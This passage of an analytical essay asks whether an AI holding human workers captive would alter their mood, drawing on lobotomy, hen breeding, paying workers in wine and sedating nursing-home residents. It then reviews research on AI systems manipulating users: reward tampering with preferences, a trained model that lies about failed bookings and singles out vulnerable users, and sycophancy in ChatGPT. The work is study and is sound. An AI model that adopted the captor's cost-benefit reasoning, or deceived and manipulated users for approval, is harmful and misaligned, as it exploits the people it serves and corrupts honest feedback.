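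An AI would have little reason to remove bodily pain, because pain helps protect the workers it needs from injury. A captive's misery is more likely to come from fear, boredom and the loss of her family. Dulling that misery without dulling everything else is a different problem, which surgeons once tried to solve.

### What lobotomy did

Lobotomy, also called leucotomy, cut connections between the front of the brain and the rest of it. Surgeons began using it in 1935 and performed it on tens of thousands of people, mostly patients in mental hospitals whom no other treatment had helped. It often relieved distress. Patients with cancer would say they still had their pain but it no longer bothered them.

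The largest follow-up is Tooth and Newton's *Leucotomy in England and Wales 1942–1954* (1961), a government survey of 10,365 patients. It classed 41% as recovered or greatly improved, 28% as slightly improved, 25% as unchanged and 2% as worse; the other 4% had died. Walter Freeman and James Watts, who made the operation popular in the United States, had earlier reported that 63% of their first 200 patients improved, 23% stayed the same and 14% got worse or died.

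These figures probably overstate how well the operation worked. Freeman and Watts were judging their own work, neither survey compared the patients with similar people who had not had surgery, and some patients would have recovered anyway. A patient also counted as "improved" if she had stopped screaming and could go home, even if she then sat in a chair until her family told her to get up. Freeman and Watts described inertia and a lack of ambition as common after-effects. Some patients did go back to work, more often to a familiar routine than to anything that required planning.

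Lobotomy would probably be a poor choice for an optimiser, because it removed the worry that makes a person miserable together with the initiative that makes her check a bearing without being asked. The mechanic could still carry crates and perhaps follow instructions through an earpiece. But about one in twenty-five workers would die during or soon after surgery if the AI's surgeons did no better than the British ones, and a quarter of the operations would change nothing.

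Lobotomy, in which surgeons pushed a blunt tool into the brain largely by feel, is not a fair guide to every future alteration. Modern implants are far more selective. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos et al., 2021) describes a severely depressed woman whose implant detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms and responded by stimulating another site for a few seconds. Her symptoms eased within days, and she was in remission some months later.

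This is closer to a raised baseline than what happened at the pedal, because the device is inactive most of the time and acts only when her mood is about to drop. It is still a single case, and her doctors spent days testing sites in her brain and asking her how each one felt. She wanted to get well, so she had good reason to answer truthfully. A captive who suspected what the implant was for might not, and an AI that couldn't trust her answers would have to judge by her work, where it would again risk confusing wanting with liking. We also can't infer from the treatment of an illness what would happen to a healthy woman whose low mood is a reasonable response to being held prisoner.

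### What a better mood adds

An optimiser would gain more from raising people's baseline happiness if happiness itself made them work better. Two studies of ordinary people suggest that it does, modestly.

Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, ran experiments with more than 700 participants in Britain. Participants had ten minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could, and earned money for each correct answer. The researchers first made some of them happier by showing them a comedy clip or giving them chocolate, fruit and drinks. Those people got about 12% more done because they attempted more sums, with no gain in accuracy. In a further comparison, people who had recently suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family were less happy and also did worse, but these events weren't randomly assigned, so other differences might explain part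 of that result.

Bellet, De Neve and Ward, in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, followed about 1,800 sales workers at 11 call centres of the telecoms company BT for six months. Each week the workers reported how happy they were by choosing a face from a row. Because good sales also cheer people up, the researchers used the weather outside each call centre to estimate the effect of happiness on sales. Local weather affects the workers' moods but not the customers, who ring from all over the country. Happier workers sold more, by about 13% in the figure that Oxford University publicised. They did so by getting through calls faster and turning more of them into sales, not by working longer hours.

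The weather can substitute for an experiment only if it affects sales through mood alone. A gloomy sky might also make people sleepy, for instance. The studies still support each other, since one used random assignment but an artificial task, while the other looked at a real job without random assignment.

Both studies concern small changes in the mood of people who were free to leave and had not had their brains altered. The students were paid for each sum and the sales staff had targets and careers, so a good mood seems to have helped them pursue things they already wanted. It would be rash to extrapolate and expect twice as much output from someone five times as happy. The result for accuracy is another reason for caution, because an AI that needs careful repairs would benefit more from a mechanic who misses fewer cracks than from one who inspects more blades.

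A 12% gain is also small compared with the cost of surgery. In the worked example, the unaltered mechanic brings in 0.25 per period. If she succeeds 12% more often for the same bonus, the AI's profit rises to 0.28. An alteration that costs 0.5 would take nearly 17 periods to pay for itself, against about 4.5 for guilt or inspiration. On this evidence, an AI would try to improve its mechanics' mood with comedies well before it tried surgery. Surgery for that purpose would be worthwhile only if it also prevented a lot of sabotage or illness.

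### Matching the design to the work

How useful a mechanic remains depends as much on what the AI needs from her as on how it makes her content. The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, most of which comes from rats, patients or volunteers, not altered workers.

| Work | Free pleasure | Earned pleasure | Raised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauling and digging | Stops | Continues, perhaps harder than before | Continues if she has another reason to do it |
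| Repairs dictated step by step | Stops | Continues while the AI can check each step | Continues if she has another reason to do it |
| Finding faults the AI can't see | Stops | Unreliable, because faking success also pays | Likely to survive if small worries still register |
| Restarting the AI after a power failure | Stops | Fails if the rewards stop with the AI | Survives if the change needs no upkeep |

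Free pleasure therefore suits only an optimiser that needs people merely to exist or to give high survey scores. Earned pleasure suits the simple, closely monitored work that an AI would automate first. As the remaining jobs depended more on attention that nobody can monitor, raising workers' baseline contentment would become more attractive, because it interferes least with how they already think.

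Raising a worker's baseline mood gives the AI the least control over her because it adds no motive for repairing turbines. The AI would still have to offer her something or threaten her. She would also keep her other wants. Habib and colleagues' patient was cheerful and unafraid, but she had a will of her own, and a captive with her temperament might try to escape without fearing the guards.

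## What owners and employers have done to hens and to workers

No employer has had a safe way to raise a healthy worker's baseline mood. But farmers have long changed their animals through breeding, and employers have long given workers alcohol and other drugs. Egg farming is probably the nearest real case to the power station. The farmer needs the hen's output, the hen can't leave, and her feelings matter to a farmer who cares only about profit only when they affect the eggs.

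### Muir's hens

Hens in crowded cages peck at one another, and sometimes pull out feathers or kill and eat their cagemates. Farmers usually limit the damage by dimming the lights and trimming the hens' beaks, which is painful. In 1982, William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University in Indiana, began trying to breed a hen that wouldn't need these measures.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, caged hens with the same father together and either bred from the whole family or rejected it, depending on how the group had done. The cages held nine birds, according to a later review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone and had no cagemates to peck them.

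Eggs per hen rose from 91 a year to 237, mostly because hens survived for an average of 348 days of the year instead of 169. They also laid on 68% of days, up from 52%.

The method worked because it counted the harm that hens do to each other. Suppose an aggressive hen lays ten extra eggs a year by driving her eight cagemates away from the food, and each of them lays three fewer. A breeder who counts each hen's eggs separately will breed from her, even though the cage has lost 14 eggs overall. If the breeder counts the whole cage's eggs instead, that loss shows up and her family is rejected.

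Commercial breeders had in effect been making the first choice. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a commercial line that breeders had selected for about twenty years by how well hens laid in individual cages. These hens laid more eggs than Muir's when caged alone, but fewer in cages of twelve. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in the shared cages had died, against 20% of Muir's hens and 54% of an unselected control line. Durham (2009) announced these figures for the US Department of Agriculture in *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard*. The figures overstate what an ordinary farm would gain, because the researchers kept the lights bright and left the beaks untrimmed so that nothing would suppress the pecking.

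An AI that judged its mechanics one at a time could make the same mistake as the commercial breeders. It might keep a mechanic who completed the most repairs by hiding the good tools from the others. If it judged whole crews, it would favour people who got on with each other. An optimiser therefore has a reason to reduce the misery that captives cause one another, even if reducing misery is not itself one of its goals.

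In 1994, Muir told The Christian Science Monitor (*Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*) that his birds could save a business with ten million hens up to $4 million a year, or 40 cents a hen. This was his own estimate for his own birds. An alteration that cost more than 40 cents a hen for each year of laying would not have been worth making financially.

His line couldn't simply replace the hens on farms, which are usually crosses between two or more lines. Its offspring with a commercial line fought and died at rates closer to those of the commercial parent. Breeding companies have since taken up part of the idea. WATTAgNet's trade article *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* describes companies testing families in groups on different farms and scoring their survival, laying and temperament. Even so, *Review of Sensor Technologies in Animal Breeding*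 (2019) reports that feather pecking still occurs worldwide in every kind of commercial housing.

### Whether fewer deaths mean contentment

Besides claiming that his hens lived longer, Muir told the newspaper that a battery cage may look inhospitable to a human, but that from the bird's perspective "there's no place they'd rather be". He had some evidence that the hens were better off. Hens that aren't pecked to death avoid a horrible end, and his line also survived hot weather better than the others, which suggests that it coped better with stress in general.

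Ian Duncan, who studied poultry welfare at the University of Guelph in Ontario, told the same newspaper that a hen gets very frustrated in the hour or so before she lays an egg. She wants a nest, and a bare cage doesn't have one. *Dichotomy in choice of nest characteristics by caged laying hens* cites experiments in which hens without a suitable site paced more and sat less before laying. Hens without a nest box don't have raised levels of stress hormones, so those measurements don't clearly support the idea that this amounts to suffering. But nothing in Muir's method would have removed the frustration if it was there, because he selected for survival and eggs, and a hen that paces for an hour and then lays as usual scores as well as one that doesn't pace.

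The best evidence comes from a companion paper with the same main title, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), in which Craig and Muir tested hens after seven generations of selection. In cages of twelve, the selected hens fought less than the control line from which Muir had bred them. The two lines usually didn't differ in tests of fearfulness or in how they behaved when frustrated. Selection had reduced the fighting, which killed hens, but seems to have left their fear and frustration much as they were. In contests between pairs of males, however, the selected males were more aggressive than the control males and more often dominant.

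A hen that looks calm may not be. Muir and colleagues describe a comparison between a flighty strain, which panicked when startled, and a docile one. The flighty birds' heart rates returned to normal sooner, so the docile birds may have been too frightened to move. The paper makes a similar point about dust-bathing, which hens do to keep parasites off. Breeders could select hens that no longer dust-bathed, but those hens might still want to, and they would still have the parasites. An AI that judged its mechanics' mood by how quietly they sat could make the same mistake.

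A breeding programme can also make an animal's conditions worse. Muir and colleagues note that farmers might be able to keep calmer hens under brighter lights, in larger groups and with less space per bird. They add that an animal's ability to cope shouldn't be an excuse for extreme conditions, but a farmer who cared only about profit would keep adding hens until the losses from crowding cancelled out the value of the extra eggs. Similarly, if the AI altered the mechanics so that sleeping four to a room no longer harmed their work, it would have no reason to keep giving them their own rooms, and they might end up about as unhappy as before.

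A spokeswoman for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, a campaign group, called it absurd to spend years on a less aggressive chicken when the answer was humane housing. Muir had changed the bird so that farmers could keep the cage. If the hens were content, this was engineered contentment. Because hens breed young, Muir's seven generations took only about twelve years, whereas seven human generations would take well over a century.

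### Blind hens and red lenses

Hens peck less if they can't see each other properly. In 1985, Ali and Cheng published a study of chickens that a natural mutation had made blind from hatching. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports that these hens didn't peck each other's feathers or eat each other, and that they laid more eggs than sighted hens on less food. Ali and Cheng thought such hens could have a place in the egg industry, because farmers would make more money and the hens would live better lives. Disenhancement means removing a capacity from an animal so that it suffers less in the conditions in which it is kept, and philosophers have argued about this example since 1999.

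Breeding blind hens looks like the kind of change an optimiser would choose, but no commercial breeder had taken it up by 2014. Practical problems may explain part of this. Blind cocks had trouble mating, and Ali and Cheng's study covered only eight weeks of the hens' adult lives. Later experiments on chickens with other forms of inherited blindness gave worse results. In one, nearly 30% of the birds that were blind from hatching died, against 4% of sighted ones, and blind chicks struggled to find food. Blind adults spent less time with the flock, and some walked in circles or pecked at the air. Sandøe and colleagues suspect that Ali and Cheng's blind hens seemed well off because the sighted hens they were compared with were pecking each other so badly.

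Disgust may also have mattered. Most people find the idea of breeding blind hens repellent, and a company selling the hens' eggs would need those people as customers.

Randall Wise, the son of a California poultry farmer, tried to get a similar effect with red contact lenses. His father had noticed that hens with cataracts stopped pecking one another. According to TIME's *Colored contact lenses for chickens?*, a pair cost about 20 cents and would last the year or so that a hen lays. Wise said hens wearing them were calmer and less stressed, and needed less food per dozen eggs. According to VICE's *Chickens Are the Original Hipsters*, studies his company paid for also found fewer deaths.

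*Red Contact Lenses for Chickens* (1992), a news release from the campaign group United Poultry Concerns, describes an experiment with the lenses on about 1,000 hens at a university in California. Workers complained that the birds pecked at the air and kept rubbing their eyes on their wings. A veterinary eye specialist examined several hens and reported that the lenses seemed to cause ulcers on the cornea, which are painful and can lead to blindness. A scientist who had helped develop the lenses replied that they did no harm if the bird's third eyelid could move freely underneath. The campaigners also argued that chickens in chronic pain tend to become less active, so the calm that Wise was selling might have been a sign of distress.

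Almost no farmers bought the lenses, and his company eventually folded. Large farms mostly relied on trimming beaks, which also alters the hen but doesn't make her any more content. She is as eager to peck as before, but her pecks do less harm. Muir and colleagues estimate that trimming exposes billions of chickens to pain every year, but it protects the eggs and doesn't require farmers to fit lenses into hens' eyes.

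Laws have since done more than profit to change how hens live. *Comparison of Changes in the Plumage and Body Condition* reports that the European Union has banned conventional cages since 2012 and that several member states, including Germany and the Netherlands, have also banned beak trimming. By 2025, several American states had banned the sale of eggs from hens in such cages. These laws make a calm temperament more valuable to breeders, because commercial hens descend from birds selected in cages for over seventy years and tend to peck each other in large flocks. Farmers who may not trim beaks have few other ways to protect them.

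### Chickens that grow too fast

Breeding has made some kinds of suffering worse in broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat. Breeders have selected them for decades to grow quickly on little food, and a modern broiler reaches slaughter weight in about six weeks. Many have trouble walking, and some die because their hearts and lungs can't keep up with their growth. Muir and colleagues explain that a bird may cope less well with stress and disease when production uses up too much of its resources, and suggest that breeders may have to give growth less priority.

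A farmer has only a limited reason to keep his birds healthy. Suppose, for illustration, that a faster-growing bird yields 10% more meat but that an extra 2% of the flock dies. The farmer still earns about 8% more, before counting feed, even if a quarter of the survivors are lame. A lame bird has put on nearly all its weight by the time its legs hurt, and the farmer will slaughter it before the damage costs him much more. An AI that expected to replace its human mechanics within a year could treat their bodies the same way.

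The broilers' parents inherit the same appetite, but they have to live for a year or more and reproduce. If they ate as much as they wanted, they would become obese, many would die early, and the rest would produce fewer fertile eggs. Producers therefore ration their food severely, especially while the birds are growing. The birds behave as if they are hungry for much of that time, pacing, pecking at objects that aren't food and drinking more than they need.

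Rationing remains standard practice. Breeders could reduce the hunger by selecting birds with smaller appetites, but their offspring would probably grow more slowly, and buyers pay for fast growth. The owner would lose money by removing the hunger, because it comes from the same trait as the profit. The by-product argument usually assumes instead that suffering persists because nobody bothers to remove it. Where breeds have changed, the pressure has come from outside. Supermarkets in the Netherlands, for example, moved their fresh chicken to slower-growing breeds after a long campaign against the fast-growing ones.

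### Wine, coca and amphetamines

Employers can't breed their workers, but they can give them drugs. From the seventeenth century, farmers in the Western Cape of South Africa paid their workers partly in wine, a practice known as the dop system, after the Afrikaans word for a tot of drink. *Alcohol Use, Working Conditions, Job Benefits* (2014) mentions reports that some farms served wine five times a day. The wine was poor, so it cost the farmers little. *Occupational Syndemics in Farmworkers in the Cape Winelands, South Africa* (2025) describes the practice as a way to control workers and keep their labour cheap.

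Paying workers partly in wine is unlikely to have made anyone work better. The 2014 study lists lost productivity and injuries among the consequences of heavy drinking. But the wine could still help a farmer meet the participation constraint, because it cost him little and workers who valued it would accept less money to stay. Workers who came to depend on it would also find it harder to leave, since dependence may have made their outside option worse.

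Giving vineyard workers wine no doubt made their long days easier to bear, but it also added to their misery. *The 'dop' system around Stellenbosch* (1998), by te Water Naude, Mahomed and colleagues, reports that 9.5% of the farms surveyed in one wine district gave workers wine under this system, affecting an estimated 780 workers. Men most commonly received 750 ml a day, a full bottle. Wages and social conditions on these farms were poor, and the most common health problem was malnutrition among the children. In another case, wine contaminated with an insecticide poisoned 24 workers.

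The system was illegal by then. The survey dates the ban to 1928, while the 2014 study dates it to 1961, with a loophole that let farmers keep giving wine as a gift or reward. London (1999), in *The `dop' system, alcohol abuse and social control amongst farm workers*, thought that a minority of farms still practised it. South Africa passed another law against it in 2003. *The Dop System of Alcohol Distribution is Dead* (2019) argues that the practice has ended, though it reports that many people believe it continues. Heavy drinking has continued in the farming districts.

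Coca had a more direct effect on output. Workers at the silver mines of Potosí chewed coca leaves, which contain a small amount of cocaine and dull hunger and tiredness. Some Spanish churchmen wanted to ban the leaf because of its place in Andean religion, but officials feared that the mines could not run without it, and the trade continued. Coca helped workers keep carrying ore on little food. It gave them some relief, but it didn't feed them or make the mine less dangerous, and it may have let mine owners provide less. However, Andean people had chewed coca long before the Spanish arrived, and most miners bought their own, so it is a weaker example than the wine of an employer altering workers.

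Armies have used much stronger stimulants. During the invasion of France in 1940, German forces received millions of tablets of methamphetamine, and British and American forces later used amphetamine. These drugs keep tired soldiers awake and often make them feel confident and cheerful, so for some hours an army gets both effort and good spirits from them. Exhaustion follows, and repeated use can lead to dependence and poor judgement. Germany tightened its controls on methamphetamine in 1941, though its forces continued to use it.

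Of all these drugs, stimulants come closest to suiting an optimiser, since they improve mood and output together. But both suffer afterwards. An army can accept this for a three-day battle, and an AI might do the same in an emergency. Stimulants would be a poor choice for a mechanic whom the AI needs for ten years, particularly if confidence makes her check her work less carefully.

### Quiet residents

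Nursing-home residents produce nothing for the home, which earns its income by housing and caring for them. An understaffed home needs them to take up little of its workers' time. Human Rights Watch's *They Want Docile* (2018) reports that in an average week, American nursing homes gave antipsychotic drugs to more than 179,000 people who had no diagnosis for which the drugs were approved. Most had dementia. Human Rights Watch visited 109 homes and interviewed 323 people, including 74 residents.

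The drugs made people sleepy and easier to manage. One social worker said a common reason for prescribing them was that a resident constantly called out for help. Experts think a home needs at least 4.1 to 4.8 hours of nursing time per resident per day, but almost a thousand homes reported fewer than three, and sedating residents was a way to cope with the shortage.

Antipsychotics can relieve distress in some people with dementia, and American psychiatric guidelines allow them when other approaches have failed, though the guidelines describe the likely benefit as small at best. The drugs nearly double the risk of death in older people with dementia. The residents in the report mostly don't describe relief. An 81-year-old man said that he couldn't think or talk until the pills wore off, and that the home threatened to remove him when he asked not to take them. A 62-year-old woman said that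 she slept all the time and had to ask people what day it was. Human Rights Watch mostly chose homes that used the drugs more than average, so these accounts don't describe a typical resident. But they show that a person can become quiet without feeling better, and may still need help when too sedated to call for it.

Federal rules already prohibited giving drugs for the convenience of staff. One home in Kansas halved its use in six months, so the drugging was avoidable, but it has continued. In March 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published two reports based on 40 inspections. *Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* found that homes had given the drugs to people with dementia to manage their behaviour "for the benefit of staff". *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia*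 found that some homes had hidden this with false diagnoses of schizophrenia. The government publishes how many residents of each home take antipsychotics and counts this towards the home's star rating, but leaves out people with schizophrenia, so a false diagnosis improved the rating. According to the same report, false diagnoses also made residents' care worse and let homes get round Medicare safeguards for residents.

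LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, points out that the inspections took place between 2018 and 2021, so they can't show how common the practice is now. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (May 2026), an advocacy group, said that homes still used the drugs widely, but that gaps in the public data made it impossible to check the true rate at many homes. One pressure towards sedation may get worse, because the Trump administration has rescinded a federal rule on nursing-home staffing, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes*.

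### What owners changed and what they left alone

In all these cases, owners acted on behaviour that cost them money, such as pecking, tiredness or calls for help. Suffering fell when the cheapest way to stop the behaviour also removed its cause, roughly as happened with the pecking among Muir's hens. It remained when suppressing the behaviour without removing its cause was cheaper, as with trimmed beaks and sedated residents. If the suffering cost owners nothing, or came with a profitable trait, they usually left it in place until somebody forced them to act. *The Role of Genetic Selection on Agonistic Behavior and Welfare* (2020), an article about pigs, states that breeding companies depend on profit, so they won't adopt animals selected against harmful behaviour unless the traits that improve welfare also improve production.

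These cases support the prediction that an optimiser would aim for compliance and make people content only where that was the easiest way to get it. But they are not a fair sample, because campaigners and public health researchers look for abuses. They don't investigate offices that give staff free coffee, although coffee is also a drug, and employers supply it partly because it keeps people working. It does most staff no harm, and they like it.

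The owners also had crude tools. No sedative can yet take away the distress of a woman with dementia while leaving her alert. A breeder who can measure only eggs and deaths can't select for how a hen feels. With better tools, it might have been cheaper to make the hens and the residents content than to trim beaks or sedate people. We can learn from these cases how owners choose among the methods they have, but an advanced AI may have other methods.

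Laws and public opinion ended the use of some of the worst cages and made it a crime to pay workers in wine. An AI in full control would face no such pressure. But disgust at tampering with animals may also have helped to keep blind hens off farms, and that disgust would not stop an AI from trying an alteration that really did relieve suffering.

These owners also weren't optimisers with a single goal. Some farmers care about their animals, and many do what their parents did. The dop system lasted for about three centuries even though it damaged the workers whom the farms depended on, and habit and racial prejudice probably had as much to do with that as profit. We therefore can't assume that a practice was profitable because it lasted, and an AI optimising only for grape production might have abandoned the dop system within a year.

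The biggest difference between the farm and the power station is what the captives can do. A miserable hen can kill her cagemates, but she can't plan to damage the farm, hide a fault in the machinery or persuade the other hens to stop laying. A farmer therefore loses much less by ignoring her frustration than an AI would lose by ignoring a mechanic's.

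## Whether AI systems change the people whose approval they seek

Many companies train today's AI systems on something that people produce, such as ratings, clicks or time spent on an app, though these systems don't hold anyone captive. If training rewards a chatbot whenever a user gives it a thumbs-up, the chatbot depends on a human output, much as the AI in the power station depends on repairs. It can get more thumbs-up by serving people better or by changing them so that they approve more readily.

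The analogy is limited because a user can close the window, which gives her a much better outside option than a captive has. Approval is also an unusual output, because a chatbot that makes a user easier to please gets what its training rewards, like Towell's AI that maximises happiness scores. Evidence from chatbots may therefore lead us to overestimate how much an AI that needed physical work would gain by changing what people want.

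### Preferences that an AI can influence

Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that gives each of its actions a score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that this usually treats a person's preferences as fixed, although the system's actions may change them. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the system. If the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, and this leads to situation *s′*, the person's score for it is

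*R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*).

The action also affects her next cognitive state, so she can later give the same action a different score because of what the system has done to her.

In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied.

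Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose Alice is either worried or soothed, and that each week the assistant either encourages her to eat well or soothes her. If it soothes her, she is in the soothed state the following week. If it encourages her, she is in the worried state. She gives these scores:

| | Encouragement | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Worried Alice | 4 | −6 |
| Soothed Alice | 1 | 10 |

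Alice starts worried. Over ten weeks, encouraging her earns the assistant 4 points a week, or 40 in total. Soothing her earns −6 in the first week and 10 in each of the other nine, or 84. The assistant therefore scores more than twice as much by changing her as by giving her the help she asked for. Soothing is ahead by the third week, 14 to 12. Altering a mechanic also yields a net gain only if she keeps working for long enough, but here the only loss is one bad score.

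These totals use whatever preferences Alice has in each week. They change if a single version of her scores all ten weeks.

| Whose preferences do the scoring | Ten weeks of encouragement | Ten weeks of soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's in each week | 40 | 84 |
| Alice's at the start | 40 | −60 |
| Alice's at the end | 40 | 100 |

The assistant has the strongest reason to change her if it aims to satisfy her later preferences. It would then soothe her even if it had only one week, because she would approve by the end of that week. It would not soothe her if it aimed to satisfy her earlier preferences instead.

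We can't tell from the numbers which version of Alice should do the scoring. If we replaced soothing with an exercise class that she hates at first and then comes to love, the table would stay the same, but most people would probably side with the later Alice.

Carroll and colleagues show that serving a person's original preferences can go wrong too. If Alice had already been soothed when the developers measured her preferences, the assistant would keep her that way even if she began to worry again. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

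Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each can either reward influence people may not want or make the system too cautious to be very useful. One cautious objective forbids any behaviour that some possible version of the person would like less than having no AI. In another of their examples, an AI could turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is glad of the change. Under this objective, the AI can only do nothing.

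### Picking out the users who can be manipulated

Carroll and colleagues analysed which behaviour would score best, but training doesn't always find that behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether it would do so. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the newly trained model, and repeated the process.

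They used four kinds of conversation. In the first, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In the second, it tried to book tickets with a tool that failed without users seeing it. In the third, users asked it political questions, and in the fourth, it advised people who were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time.

When all the users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, claimed failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users such encouragement and gave the other 98% suitable advice. Background descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the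 therapist, but the model still learned to identify them when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

In the therapy conversations, the model found people who would already reward what it said, much as an optimiser might look for mechanics who already love turbines. It didn't make anyone vulnerable. The advice conversations come closer to changing people. Those users were undecided, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful choice. Many more users then made that choice, and their later ratings rose because Williams and colleagues had designed the simulation so that users would enjoy it, a set-up the researchers call unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training can favour changing people when doing so raises the score, but it involved no real users, so it can't show how often real people would reward being changed.

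Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the data. This stopped the first model from lying about bookings, but the model began talking users out of their trips instead.

### When the model can't tell who wants approval

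Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's message reveals. Williams and colleagues' model had access to clues about which users would reward sycophancy, but those clues may be missing in practice.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in emotional conversations with simulated users, using the users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied the share of users, from none to half, who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in half of the posts.

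Before this training, the model told about 34% of the blameworthy writers that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to the share of users who wanted validation. When no users wanted validation, the figure barely changed, so the reward caused sycophancy only when some users wanted it. The model could still tell the two groups of writers apart as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with writers in both.

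The figure rose by 11 points even for writers who asked the model to say if they were wrong, compared with 13 points for those who made no request. When Zhang and colleagues let the model see what each user wanted during training, it mostly singled out particular users, as Williams and colleagues' model had. At least 96% of the time, it sided with users who wanted validation, regardless of who was at fault, while it became stricter with the others.

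Common tests of sycophancy missed the change almost entirely, and the tests Williams and colleagues used had a similar problem. A developer could therefore train a model to manipulate people without intending to or noticing. Zhang and colleagues mainly used one small model and one family of simulated users. They also found higher rates of endorsement in five of six published models that other developers had trained for empathy. However, those models differ from their originals in several ways, so the training on users' reactions may not explain all of the increase.

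### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

A real product had this problem in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but it hadn't established how much each contributed.

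Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' reactions. Users' approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret what pleased them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts readers at first but later makes them trust the site less. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction would not help Alice, because soothing her looks better the longer the assistant's developers measure her satisfaction.

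Some developers avoid training directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on commercial chat models, calls models that predict these reactions unsuitable for direct training. One reason is that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a chat model could learn to flatter. The developers used the predictions only as an extra score for ranking possible replies.

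### What people approve of in conversations with Claude

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

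In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, users gave a larger share of thumbs-up than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. Approval was also above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average where they had acted against their values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. People can object to a change only if they notice it, and someone with a new false belief usually thinks she has learned something.

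These ratings don't prove that the risky replies caused the approval. People chose whether to rate a conversation, and no one knows how they would have rated a different reply. In most of the worrying conversations, users had also asked for validation or instructions, so Claude was often giving them what they already wanted.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Such models predict which replies people would prefer, and developers use them as a reward in training. When the researchers used the model to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to bring out the problem, the share of risky replies changed little. This kind of reward seems safer than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it gives little protection.

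### How far conversation can change people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to measure how much an AI can change people's minds when instructed to try. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved people by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat. AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat professional fundraisers, by 5.9 points.

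In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers who were free to use their usual skills.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the speed and length of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims.

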